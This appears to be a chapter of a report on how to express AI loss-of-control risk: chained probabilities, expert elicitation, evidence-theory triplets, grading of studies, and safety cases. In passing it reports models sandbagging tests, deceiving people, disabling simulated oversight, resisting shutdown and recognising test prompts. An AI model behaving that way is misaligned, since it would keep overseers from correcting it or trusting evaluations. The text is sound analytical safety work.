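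Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low an estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophe very likely, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 per cent, and they often judge later steps without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Small errors at each step then compound. Six steps at 80 per cent each give 26 per cent overall, but lowering each step to 65 per cent gives under 8 per cent. Critics also complain that a chain describes one route to the failure and leaves out others.

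In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, and so estimated his overall chance at 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the next year. One outcome can't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but a candidate who had survived five stages would surely have had a better than even chance at the sixth.

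Defenders of decomposition reply that people also make the opposite mistake, because a detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a suspension would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, even though a suspension following an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good way to avoid this error.

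The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome the chain describes. Somebody could list six things that must all go right for humanity to stay safe, give each 80 per cent, and conclude that the chance of disaster is 74 per cent. Analysts can check for this bias by building the chain both ways, asking the experts for a direct estimate of the whole failure, and investigating any large gap. If the failure can happen by several independent routes, each with probability *P*ₖ, analysts can combine them as 1 − Π(1 − *P*ₖ). The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a single long chain, but a weaker reason to give up on decomposition.

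Uncertainty about the probability of each step further complicates the estimate. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence at about 1.6 per cent as a best estimate, and argued that averages mislead when the conditional probabilities could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 30 or 90 per cent, independently of the others. The average of the product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 per cent, but the median is only 2 per cent, because a few combinations with very high products pull the average up. Bates is right that the risk is then probably lower than the average. Someone betting on whether the catastrophe will happen should still use the average, because those few combinations account for most of the danger.

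### SaferAI's method

Murray and colleagues combine scenarios, steps and elicitation in a six-stage procedure, which they have tested in depth only on AI-assisted cyberattacks. They first choose scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and type of attack. Their examples of each give 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that covers the most important ones.

They then break each scenario into parts. For a cyberattack, the expected yearly damage is

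attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and do $5 million of damage with each success. The expected annual damage is $100 million. If AI raises the attempts to 30 per group and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected damage rises to $225 million. These figures are invented too. Success depends on completing a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code there.

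The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, from past incidents where possible. The fourth is to choose measurable signs of what an AI system can do, mostly scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The researchers then ask experts how the risk depends on these signs. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if the hardest coding task its AI could reliably solve were a particular one from the benchmark. The experts use IDEA to answer for about five levels of difficulty, while experienced forecasters probe their reasons. When a new model comes out, the researchers can use its score to estimate the risk without interviewing the experts again.

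Finally, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each part of the model from that expert's distributions, and calculates the result. It repeats this many times. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, so it represents a view of the scenario that someone actually holds. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so all are weighted equally.

In one check, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities in a cyber model, along with the reasons for them, and sent the model to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, and the field has many past incidents to compare against.

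Murray and colleagues also discuss how finely to split a scenario into steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But a chain of small steps leaves out routes that an expert would allow for in an overall judgement. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, in which case the product of their estimates describes no coherent scenario. For simplicity, their current model sets the probability of unlisted routes to zero, which tends to make the answer too low.

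Murray and colleagues believe the method could extend to loss of control, though it would be harder to apply. Loss of control cannot happen without AI, so there is no baseline risk for comparison. An AI system might also deliberately do badly on the tests used to produce the estimates. The researchers expect this possibility to matter more than any other part of the calculation, because it would lower every estimate at once.

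A chain for the running example could still use the three conditions from the International AI Safety Report. As an invented illustration, experts might give a 30 per cent chance that some system has the necessary capabilities by the end of 2030, a 40 per cent chance that such a system has the propensity to use them against human control, and a 40 per cent chance that its deployment gives it the opportunity and it escapes control. They might also give a 50 per cent chance that regaining control is then extremely costly or impossible. Multiplying the four figures gives 2.4 per cent.

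With this method, a single model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills. SaferAI is experimenting with language models as substitutes for some of those experts.

### When one person gives a number

Most of the probabilities the public hears are individual estimates made without any such procedure. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance of this within the next decade was above 10 per cent. He was responding to a colleague's public resignation over AI risk. Gaydio reported that in the same post he wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence, which might arise when AI builds smarter versions of itself.

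His two statements are consistent because the estimate of more than 10 per cent covers whatever systems companies build over ten years, while "low" describes only the risk from models that already exist. He gave no number for "low". Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 25 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. Their ten-year risk is at least 12.5 per cent, even if they think today's models have almost no chance of killing everyone.

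Neither claim is an estimate for the running example, which covers a shorter period and includes losses of control that people survive. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over a decade would mean a little over 4 per cent by the end of 2030. But Hubinger is worried about systems that don't exist yet, so he presumably places most of the risk in later years. "Above 10 per cent" is also a lower limit, so someone who says it could believe the figure is 11 per cent or 90 per cent.

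Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people hear a figure from Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, as an expert estimate based on evidence, when no field has a record of predicting AI-caused extinction. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs, but thinks researchers should warn the public by explaining how things could go wrong. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI might wipe people out.

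Gold is right that readers learn little about the evidence from the figure alone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly says that people inside a lab can use "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear a warning about an aircraft. But without the number, readers would not have learned that a senior researcher thinks the risk is far above what people tolerate from a plane. It would be better to keep the number and add a range, the main reasons and a clear statement that it is a personal judgement.

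Hubinger at least said which event he meant, and the AI newsletter Interconnects credited him for it. Lists of such estimates usually mix several events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99 per cent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 20 per cent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 10 to 25 per cent for "a catastrophic outcome" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It also explains that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they are estimates for different events.

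### The running example as an elicited number

A panel that used IDEA could report the running example like this. All the figures are illustrative.

> Twenty experts estimated the probability that, by the end of 2030, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. "Extremely costly" meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The median estimate was 2 per cent and the mean was 4.7 per cent. A typical expert thought that anything from 0.3 to 8 per cent was plausible. Half of the best guesses lay between 0.5 and 6 per cent; the lowest was 0.01 per cent and the highest 30 per cent. The experts gave their estimates privately in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and each expert's estimate had equal weight. They assumed that safeguards would keep developing roughly as they are now, and allowed for slower, steady and faster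 progress in AI. The full report explains how the organisers chose the experts, and gives every anonymous estimate and the reasons for it.

The range of 0.3 to 8 per cent shows how unsure a typical expert was, which the spread of best guesses does not. Twenty experts could all give a best guess of 2 per cent while each admitted that it might be ten times too low, or they could all be confident in very different answers.

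A minister can use this statement, unlike "limited evidence, low agreement", to judge whether a programme is worth its cost. A £100 million programme that halves the chance of a £50 billion disaster is worth funding if the probability of the disaster is above 0.4 per cent. At least three-quarters of these experts gave estimates above that, so the minister can probably fund it without settling who is right. If the programme cost £1 billion, the threshold would be 4 per cent, which lies between the panel's median and its mean. The decision would then depend on how seriously the minister took the few experts with the highest estimates, so the minister would have to read their reasons.

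## The case for grading the evidence and withholding a probability

Critics object that a panel's median of 2 per cent looks like a finding when the experts had almost nothing to base it on. They would rather tell a minister how good the evidence is and how much is unknown than give a number that hides both.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a well-known version of this argument in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. A probability can come from a record of similar events, such as an insurer's count of car crashes, from a well-tested theory, or from somebody's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no such record or theory, so every published figure is a judgement, and its numerical precision makes it look more reliable than it is. They also think a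 government that restricts what people may do must give them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet this requirement. They recommend policies that would be worth having across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops their position into a case for resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage when something goes wrong.

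Grading the evidence without giving a probability works well for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better computer security. Advocates of expert elicitation can reply that a government considering an expensive measure with few other benefits, such as delaying a valuable model by two years, still has to rely on some probability, stated or not. That seems right, but it doesn't show that an expert's figure is reliable, and a minister could still be badly misled by one.

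### A die with three hidden faces

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to quantify ignorance in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. There are at least three sensible answers to how sure they should be that the next roll will show a star.

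One of the die's six faces definitely has a star, so the weight of evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Two faces definitely have no star, so the Plausibility of a star, which is one minus the weight of evidence against it, is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the three hidden faces resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the hidden faces, and seeing them would make Belief, Plausibility and probability equal.

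These ideas belong to evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn thinks it suits AI risk because most of the uncertainty is about what is on the die's faces, not how the die will land. For example, AI models in one study recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. That figure describes the models' behaviour in the simulation, but experts still don't know how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI.

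Lohn writes an assessment as a triplet: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three add up to one, and the triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, Lohn ignores the ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two:

p = C/(C + N)

Two very different triplets can therefore give the same probability.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
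|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first triplet is like the well-tested coin. Its expert claims to know everything relevant, so the minister should decide now whether a one-in-four chance is tolerable. The second is like the unknown coin, because increasing the certainty for the catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.003 would raise the probability from 25 to 50 per cent.

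The second 25 per cent also depends on Lohn's formula. An analyst who split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would get about 50 per cent from the same triplet. This is a problem for anyone who wants to convert triplets into probabilities, but it supports Lohn's main point, because a minister can learn very little about AI from a number that doubles when the analyst changes a convention.

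Triplets can also show where people disagree. Lohn notes that two groups of forecasters whose probabilities of an AI catastrophe differed by a factor of 250 could, mathematically, have had the same Belief in it. The sceptics might have had [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Nobody asked the forecasters the extra question that would have shown whether this was true.

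Defenders of probability can answer that a range or a full distribution already shows ignorance. Lohn agrees that distributions are better than single figures, but objects that analysts must assume their shape, often without good reason. Lohn's brief still recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but that they also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

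### Combining two assessments

Suppose a witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder. The accusation gives 80 per cent Belief in Mustard's guilt but not 20 per cent Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right by accident. A second witness, who is 75 per cent reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one murderer, the witnesses cannot both be reliable.

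Dempster's rule multiplies the probabilities for the two witnesses. The chance that only the first witness is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.20. The chance that only the second is reliable is 0.15, and the chance that neither is reliable is 0.05. The remaining 0.60 belongs to the impossible case in which both are reliable. The rule discards that case and divides the other three figures by 0.40 so that they sum to 1. This gives 50 per cent Belief in Mustard's guilt, 37.5 per cent in Plum's, and 12.5 per cent ignorance.

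The same steps combine the triplets of two experts on AI risk. In an invented example, one expert's triplet is [0.2, 0.3, 0.5] and the other's is [0.01, 0.6, 0.39].

- For the catastrophe: (0.2 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.39) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.085
- Against it: (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.39) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.597
- Ignorance: 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.195
- Conflict: (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.01) = 0.123

Dividing the first three by 1 − 0.123 gives about [0.097, 0.681, 0.222]. Lohn's appendix works through the same rule and two alternatives. One, Yager's rule, adds the conflict to the ignorance instead of discarding it. The other, logarithmic pooling, takes the geometric mean of the experts' figures and rescales the results to add up to one.

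| Rule | For | Against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 9.7% | 68.1% | 22.2% | 31.9% |
| Yager | 8.5% | 59.7% | 31.8% | 40.3% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 4.9% | 46.6% | 48.5% | 53.4% |

The choice of rule depends largely on whether the experts have separate evidence. Dempster's and Yager's rules treat each expert as a separate source. If two alignment researchers have read the same papers, Dempster's rule would count those papers twice and make the pair look better informed than either researcher alone. Logarithmic pooling suits them better, and leaves their combined ignorance at 48.5 per cent, between the 39 and 50 per cent they started with.

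An analyst also has to know what the rest of an expert's 100 per cent represents. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 32 per cent, because both experts have some evidence for the catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the same rule gives about 4 per cent. Anyone who works from published probabilities has to guess which the experts meant.

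In 1986 Lotfi Zadeh set out the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, one doctor is 99 per cent certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1 per cent. Another is 99 per cent certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1 per cent. A tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, so the rule discards the others and assigns it 100 per cent, although both doctors thought it very improbable.

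Defenders of the theory reply that the inputs are at fault, because neither doctor should have given the other's diagnosis a zero. If an analyst treats each doctor as 90 per cent reliable and assigns the remaining 10 per cent to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the sensible result of about 47 per cent each for meningitis and concussion and about 1 per cent for a tumour. Yager's rule avoids the absurd result even without this adjustment, by assigning almost all the weight to ignorance.

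The reply is good, but the problem can return in a less obvious form. Suppose one expert on AI has the triplet [0.99, 0.01, 0] and another has [0.01, 0.99, 0]. Dempster's rule combines them into [0.5, 0.5, 0], an even chance with no ignorance. Yager's rule gives about [0.01, 0.01, 0.98], which is almost entirely ignorance. A minister should surely hear Yager's result when two leading experts disagree this strongly. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules, and the strange results they can produce, are an important shortcoming.

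Another problem with reporting Plausibility to the public is that it is high whenever there is little evidence against a claim. A failure that someone has just made up may therefore have a Plausibility close to 100 per cent. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy. They may, but they would do so for any danger that nobody has studied, so a minister could not use them to decide which danger to tackle first.

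### Grading the studies

Lohn's triplets still come from experts, and Lohn says policymakers should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. Uuk and colleagues graded published experiments instead. They listed eight relevant properties, drawn from theoretical accounts of how AI systems might escape control. They then chose 19 studies, partly for their influence, and judged what each showed about one or more of the properties.

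Three of the researchers independently marked each study "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on three kinds of validity, and settled differences by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its designers say it measures, such as deception rather than the repetition of memorized text. Content validity is whether the test covers all of the property it is meant to measure. External validity is how far the result holds outside the test.

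A single "insufficient" mark makes a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, if most of the marks are "reasonable", the property is rated "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on whether the study's results count for or against it. If most are "caution", the rating is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". Another set of rules combines the studies of each property. Uuk and colleagues also checked how the verdicts would have changed if the markers had been stricter or more generous.

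| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter marking | More generous marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals without supervision) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but not later use) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
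| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
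| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. Many of the experiments put models in artificial crises or gave them strong prompts, so it is hard to know what the models would do in ordinary use. For the most dangerous properties, ethical limits on testing may keep the evidence weak even if the danger is large.

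The labels leave out useful information, so readers also need the table. Goal misgeneralisation and strategic deception are both labelled "weakly plausible", although the first has one study and the second has seven assessments. Autonomous replication is labelled "speculative" because two fairly sound studies disagree, but a failure mode with only one badly designed study would get the same label.

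Grades also go out of date. Uuk and colleagues' verdict on situational awareness leans against models having it, largely because of one well-designed study in which models failed the tests. But in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading models were starting to show instances of it reliably, and that models now regularly identified test prompts as tests. The difference is partly about definitions, since a model may recognise a test from memory without knowing much about itself. The verdict is probably also out of date, because Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025.

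### Will readers hear a probability?

When Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", they are summarising the evidence, not estimating a probability. They don't combine the eight verdicts into a formal overall verdict, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together.

Many readers will probably read a plausibility grade as a probability anyway. In ordinary English, an implausible story is unlikely to be true, and a scale from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible" looks like a scale from very unlikely to very likely. Specialists may make the same mistake. Uuk and colleagues leave likelihood out of their definition of plausibility, but the risk analysts whose paper they cite define it as a combination of likelihood and the strength of the supporting knowledge.

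Lohn's use of "plausibility" adds to the confusion. When there is little evidence either way, Lohn's Plausibility is close to 100 per cent, whereas Uuk and colleagues would call the claim speculative or, at most, weakly plausible. A minister who read both could reasonably conclude that they contradicted each other. "Weak evidence for" would be a safer label than "weakly plausible", because it makes clear that the evidence is what is weak.

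The label matters because people use it to set priorities. Uuk and colleagues want regulators to give loss of control proportionate attention, without dismissing it or taking resources from risks with stronger evidence. But a risk with a simple cause is easier to study than one with a complicated cause, so it will tend to have stronger evidence even if it is no more dangerous. They recognise this and advise against holding every risk to the same standard of evidence. A regulator who follows that advice needs some other way to compare the risks, which seems hard without at least a rough idea of how probable they are.

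### How two international reports word it

The two main international reviews of AI risk also give no probability for loss of control, but they don't use a formal grade. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences would be so severe. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about the three conditions for loss of control: capabilities, propensity and deployment.

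That explanation is useful, since a minister can ask for evidence on each point. But its wording is less precise than it looks, because the section uses words such as "likely" and "plausible" without defining a scale for likelihood or confidence. According to the section, for instance, loss of control would "likely" require AI systems to operate on their own for long periods. In an IPCC report, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, but here readers have to guess the probability.

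The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is a group of 40 scientists and other experts that the UN General Assembly established. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the other review, co-chairs it. The panel's preliminary report, published in July, also lacks a defined scale and uses more alarming language. It says that as people give AI systems more agency, the risk of losing control of one or more of them "grows significantly", and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this.

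"Grows significantly" gives a direction without a starting point. A risk that rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand has grown tenfold and may still be tolerable. The panel also lists examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, but because the list gives only examples, the omission doesn't show that the panel is confident about it. The panel gives no confidence rating for loss of control that a reader could check.

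In the United Nations (2026) announcement, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement concerns the evidence against catastrophe, and in Lohn's terms it means only that Plausibility is above zero. It would be true whether the probability of catastrophe were one in a million or one in two, but members of the public may well think he means something closer to one in two.

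### The running example as a grade

A panel that graded the evidence for the running example might write:

> There is weak evidence that, by the end of 2030, AI systems will operate outside anyone's control and regaining control will be extremely costly or impossible. In laboratory tests, some models have deceived people and disabled simulated oversight, often after strong prompting. The studies we graded do not establish how often models would do this in ordinary use, or whether they could keep people from regaining control. The evidence against the claim is also weak, because much of it comes from tests that older models failed. We graded studies of systems available up to mid-2025. The grades describe the evidence, not the probability of the event, so "weak evidence" does not mean that the event is unlikely.

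A minister learns more from this than from "limited evidence, low agreement", because it covers what is missing and which way the existing studies point. It also grades the evidence against the claim separately, which people who warn about a risk can easily forget to do. It still doesn't help the minister decide how much to spend.

An assessor who used Lohn's method could add a triplet. With the illustrative triplet [0.01, 0.39, 0.60], Belief in the loss of control is 1 per cent and Plausibility is 61 per cent. Anyone who knows Lohn's formula can turn this into a probability of 2.5 per cent, so the assessor has not really withheld one. But readers can see that the probability depends on little evidence and a lot of ignorance.

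Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always work as lower and upper limits on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined the judgements of experts who disagree. For a single assessor they can serve as rough limits. A £100 million programme that is worth funding at any probability above 0.4 per cent would then qualify, since even the lower limit is 1 per cent. The limits don't decide the case for a £1 billion programme, because its threshold of 4 per cent falls between 1 and 61 per cent. The minister might first pay for tests that would reduce the ignorance, if they could deliver results well before 2030.

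## The case for arguing that the risk is below a stated limit

A lift engineer has to show that the chance of a cable snapping is below an agreed limit, but doesn't need to know the exact chance. Inspectors then look for mistakes in the engineer's reasoning. Some safety engineers would treat AI in the same way. A developer would claim that the risk of its model escaping human control is below a stated limit, rather than estimate the risk itself. It would then set out its reasons and invite critics to attack them.

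Arguing that the risk is below a stated limit shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A researcher who warns about an unseen failure usually has to show that the warning deserves attention, which is hard when evidence is weak. With a safety case, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, so weak evidence counts against releasing the model.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of a case for the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The case uses an inability argument, meaning that the system is safe because it cannot do the damage. If a system could do the damage, its developer would have to argue that controls would stop it, or that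 people can trust the system not to try.

Nobody can test whether a model could carry out kinds of cyberattack that don't exist yet. The case therefore claims that if a new kind appeared, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the developer shuts the system down within one more. (The details are hypothetical.)

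The case also has to state, as "side-claims", assumptions that people easily leave out. For example, the three periods add up to seven days only if there are no delays between them. A successful rehearsal of the shutdown is good evidence only if a real emergency would go the same way.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt any part of a case. It can be evidence against a claim, a flaw in the evidence for it, or a reason why sound evidence doesn't support the claim. Here, critics could point out that past attacks went undetected for weeks, or that managers under commercial pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure.

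Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. The developer first writes a positive case in which every step follows logically from the ones below it. Critics then search for defeaters, and the developer answers them or changes the system. Finally, the developer lists the doubts that remain and decides whether they are acceptable. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, including the one at the top.

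Developers have an obvious motive to overlook defeaters. Barrett and colleagues compare developers to defence lawyers, who can argue for one side because somebody else argues for the other, and recommend that people inside and outside the company challenge the developers' arguments. An external review of one missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved credited the finding partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

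The method is harder to apply to failures that nobody has seen. Monitoring is a reasonable response to unknown attacks, but some doubt will remain about whether it would detect them. Assurance 2.0 requires assessors to evaluate the risk from that doubt, but they can hardly judge how much damage an unknown attack would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience.

### Why a long argument needs very strong parts

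Assurance 2.0 allows developers to express confidence as a probability that the argument supports the top claim, whereas the IPCC's confidence levels have no numerical meaning. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right about such days 19 times out of 20, which gives 95 per cent confidence in the forecast. Similarly, a developer could claim that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 and be 95 per cent confident in the argument. It might be more confident if it claimed only that the risk is below 1 in 100.

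The seven-day argument has seven parts. Each of the three smaller claims has evidence and a side-claim, which makes six, and the seventh is the side-claim that there are no delays. Suppose the developer is equally confident in each part and writes that confidence as *p*. There are two ways to calculate the overall confidence. The product method multiplies the parts together, and the sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, 1 − *p* for each part, and subtracts the total from 1. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent:

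Product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927

Sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9929

Whether the developer multiplies the confidence levels or adds up the doubts, it needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven parts. Barrett and colleagues assigned the parts illustrative figures ranging from 60 to 90 per cent. Multiplying these gives an overall confidence of only 17 per cent. The doubts add up to 150 per cent, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a lower limit of zero for overall confidence. A full safety case would have many more than seven parts.

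Barrett and colleagues caution that the results of both methods assume that the parts are independent and that the argument needs all of them. In practice, the same budget and staff may affect both monitoring and shutdown. However, adding up the doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence even if the parts are not independent. With seven doubts of 0.7 per cent each, overall confidence would range from about 95 per cent if the doubts never occurred together to 99.3 per cent if they always did.

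Suppose a developer has two arguments for the same claim, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is only 1 per cent. If they depend on the same assumption, it could be close to 10 per cent. A second argument is therefore most useful when it has as little as possible in common with the first.

These methods also penalise thoroughness, because adding any uncertain claim lowers the overall figure. A careful case with fifty claims can score lower than a careless one with five. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust for this by hand, which makes the result more subjective. They recommend using the figures for comparisons and advise against reading much into their absolute values. In the cyber example, refuting the doubt about undetected attacks would raise overall confidence from 17 to 25 per cent, while refuting the doubt about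 managers would raise it only to 20. Other things being equal, the developer should therefore investigate the doubt about undetected attacks first.

Many practitioners distrust the numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantifying confidence negatively and only one positively. The 99.3 per cent figure is best taken as a warning about long arguments. It would be a mistake for a regulator to make it a pass mark, because developers could enter 99.3 per cent seven times whether or not they had evidence for it.

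### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

An executive can approve a safety case without understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is becoming more likely because developers work under time pressure and AI can now produce coherent-looking safety documents. A polished case used to be good evidence that at least its writers understood the system, but it may no longer be.

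The first of two proposed additions, an Understanding Basis, explains why the argument holds together, how it connects to evidence, and whether it agrees with what outsiders know. It also lists simplifications that are strictly false and explains why they are true enough for the decision. For example, treating a rehearsed shutdown as a real one might be good enough for a harmless chatbot, but not for a system that could resist being shut down.

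The second is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide. They have to show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the decision, their framing of it, the system and the safety argument. They also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. This record could be especially useful for failures that have never been observed, because a minister would learn more from "I don't understand how the monitors would catch a model that knows about them" than from another signature.

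The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found they could apply it to both, and that looking for gaps in understanding led to changes in the system and the decision as well as the paperwork. They also devised tests for decision-makers but have not tried them, so it is unclear whether the tests would expose an executive who was bluffing.

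### When the argument is wrong

If a developer is 95 per cent confident in an argument that a risk is below one in a million, the risk may still be far higher, because there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculated probability is conditional on the calculation being sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or the arithmetic could contain a mistake.

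Let X be the failure and A the statement that the argument is sound. The failure can happen when the argument is sound or when it is not, and these cases cannot overlap, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Writing each term as a product, as in a chain of steps, gives

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that the argument fails, and the risk is one in a thousand if it does. Then

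P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.00001099

The overall risk is about 11 in a million, eleven times the risk calculated in the argument. Refining that calculation would hardly help, because the overall risk would still be 10 in a million even if the calculated risk were zero. Halving the chance that the argument is flawed would reduce the overall risk to about 6 in a million, so the developer should spend its money on checking the argument.

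Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes them in discussing a talk by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the underlying theory contains a mistake would probably matter far more than a probability that small.

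The hardest term to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. It is roughly the probability someone would give if they had never heard the argument, which for an unseen AI failure means an expert's credence. It is below 100 per cent because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If this term were 2.5 per cent instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk in the example would be about 251 in a million. Safety engineers can therefore avoid estimating the failure's probability only when the chance of a flawed argument is tiny.

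Premises sometimes turn out to be false. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* listed filters that block dangerous requests among the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from known types of these weapons "very low but not negligible". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors may be an unlikely source of a biological weapon, so this may have added little risk. But anyone who checked only the logic of the February argument would have missed the problem.

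### The words in developers' risk reports

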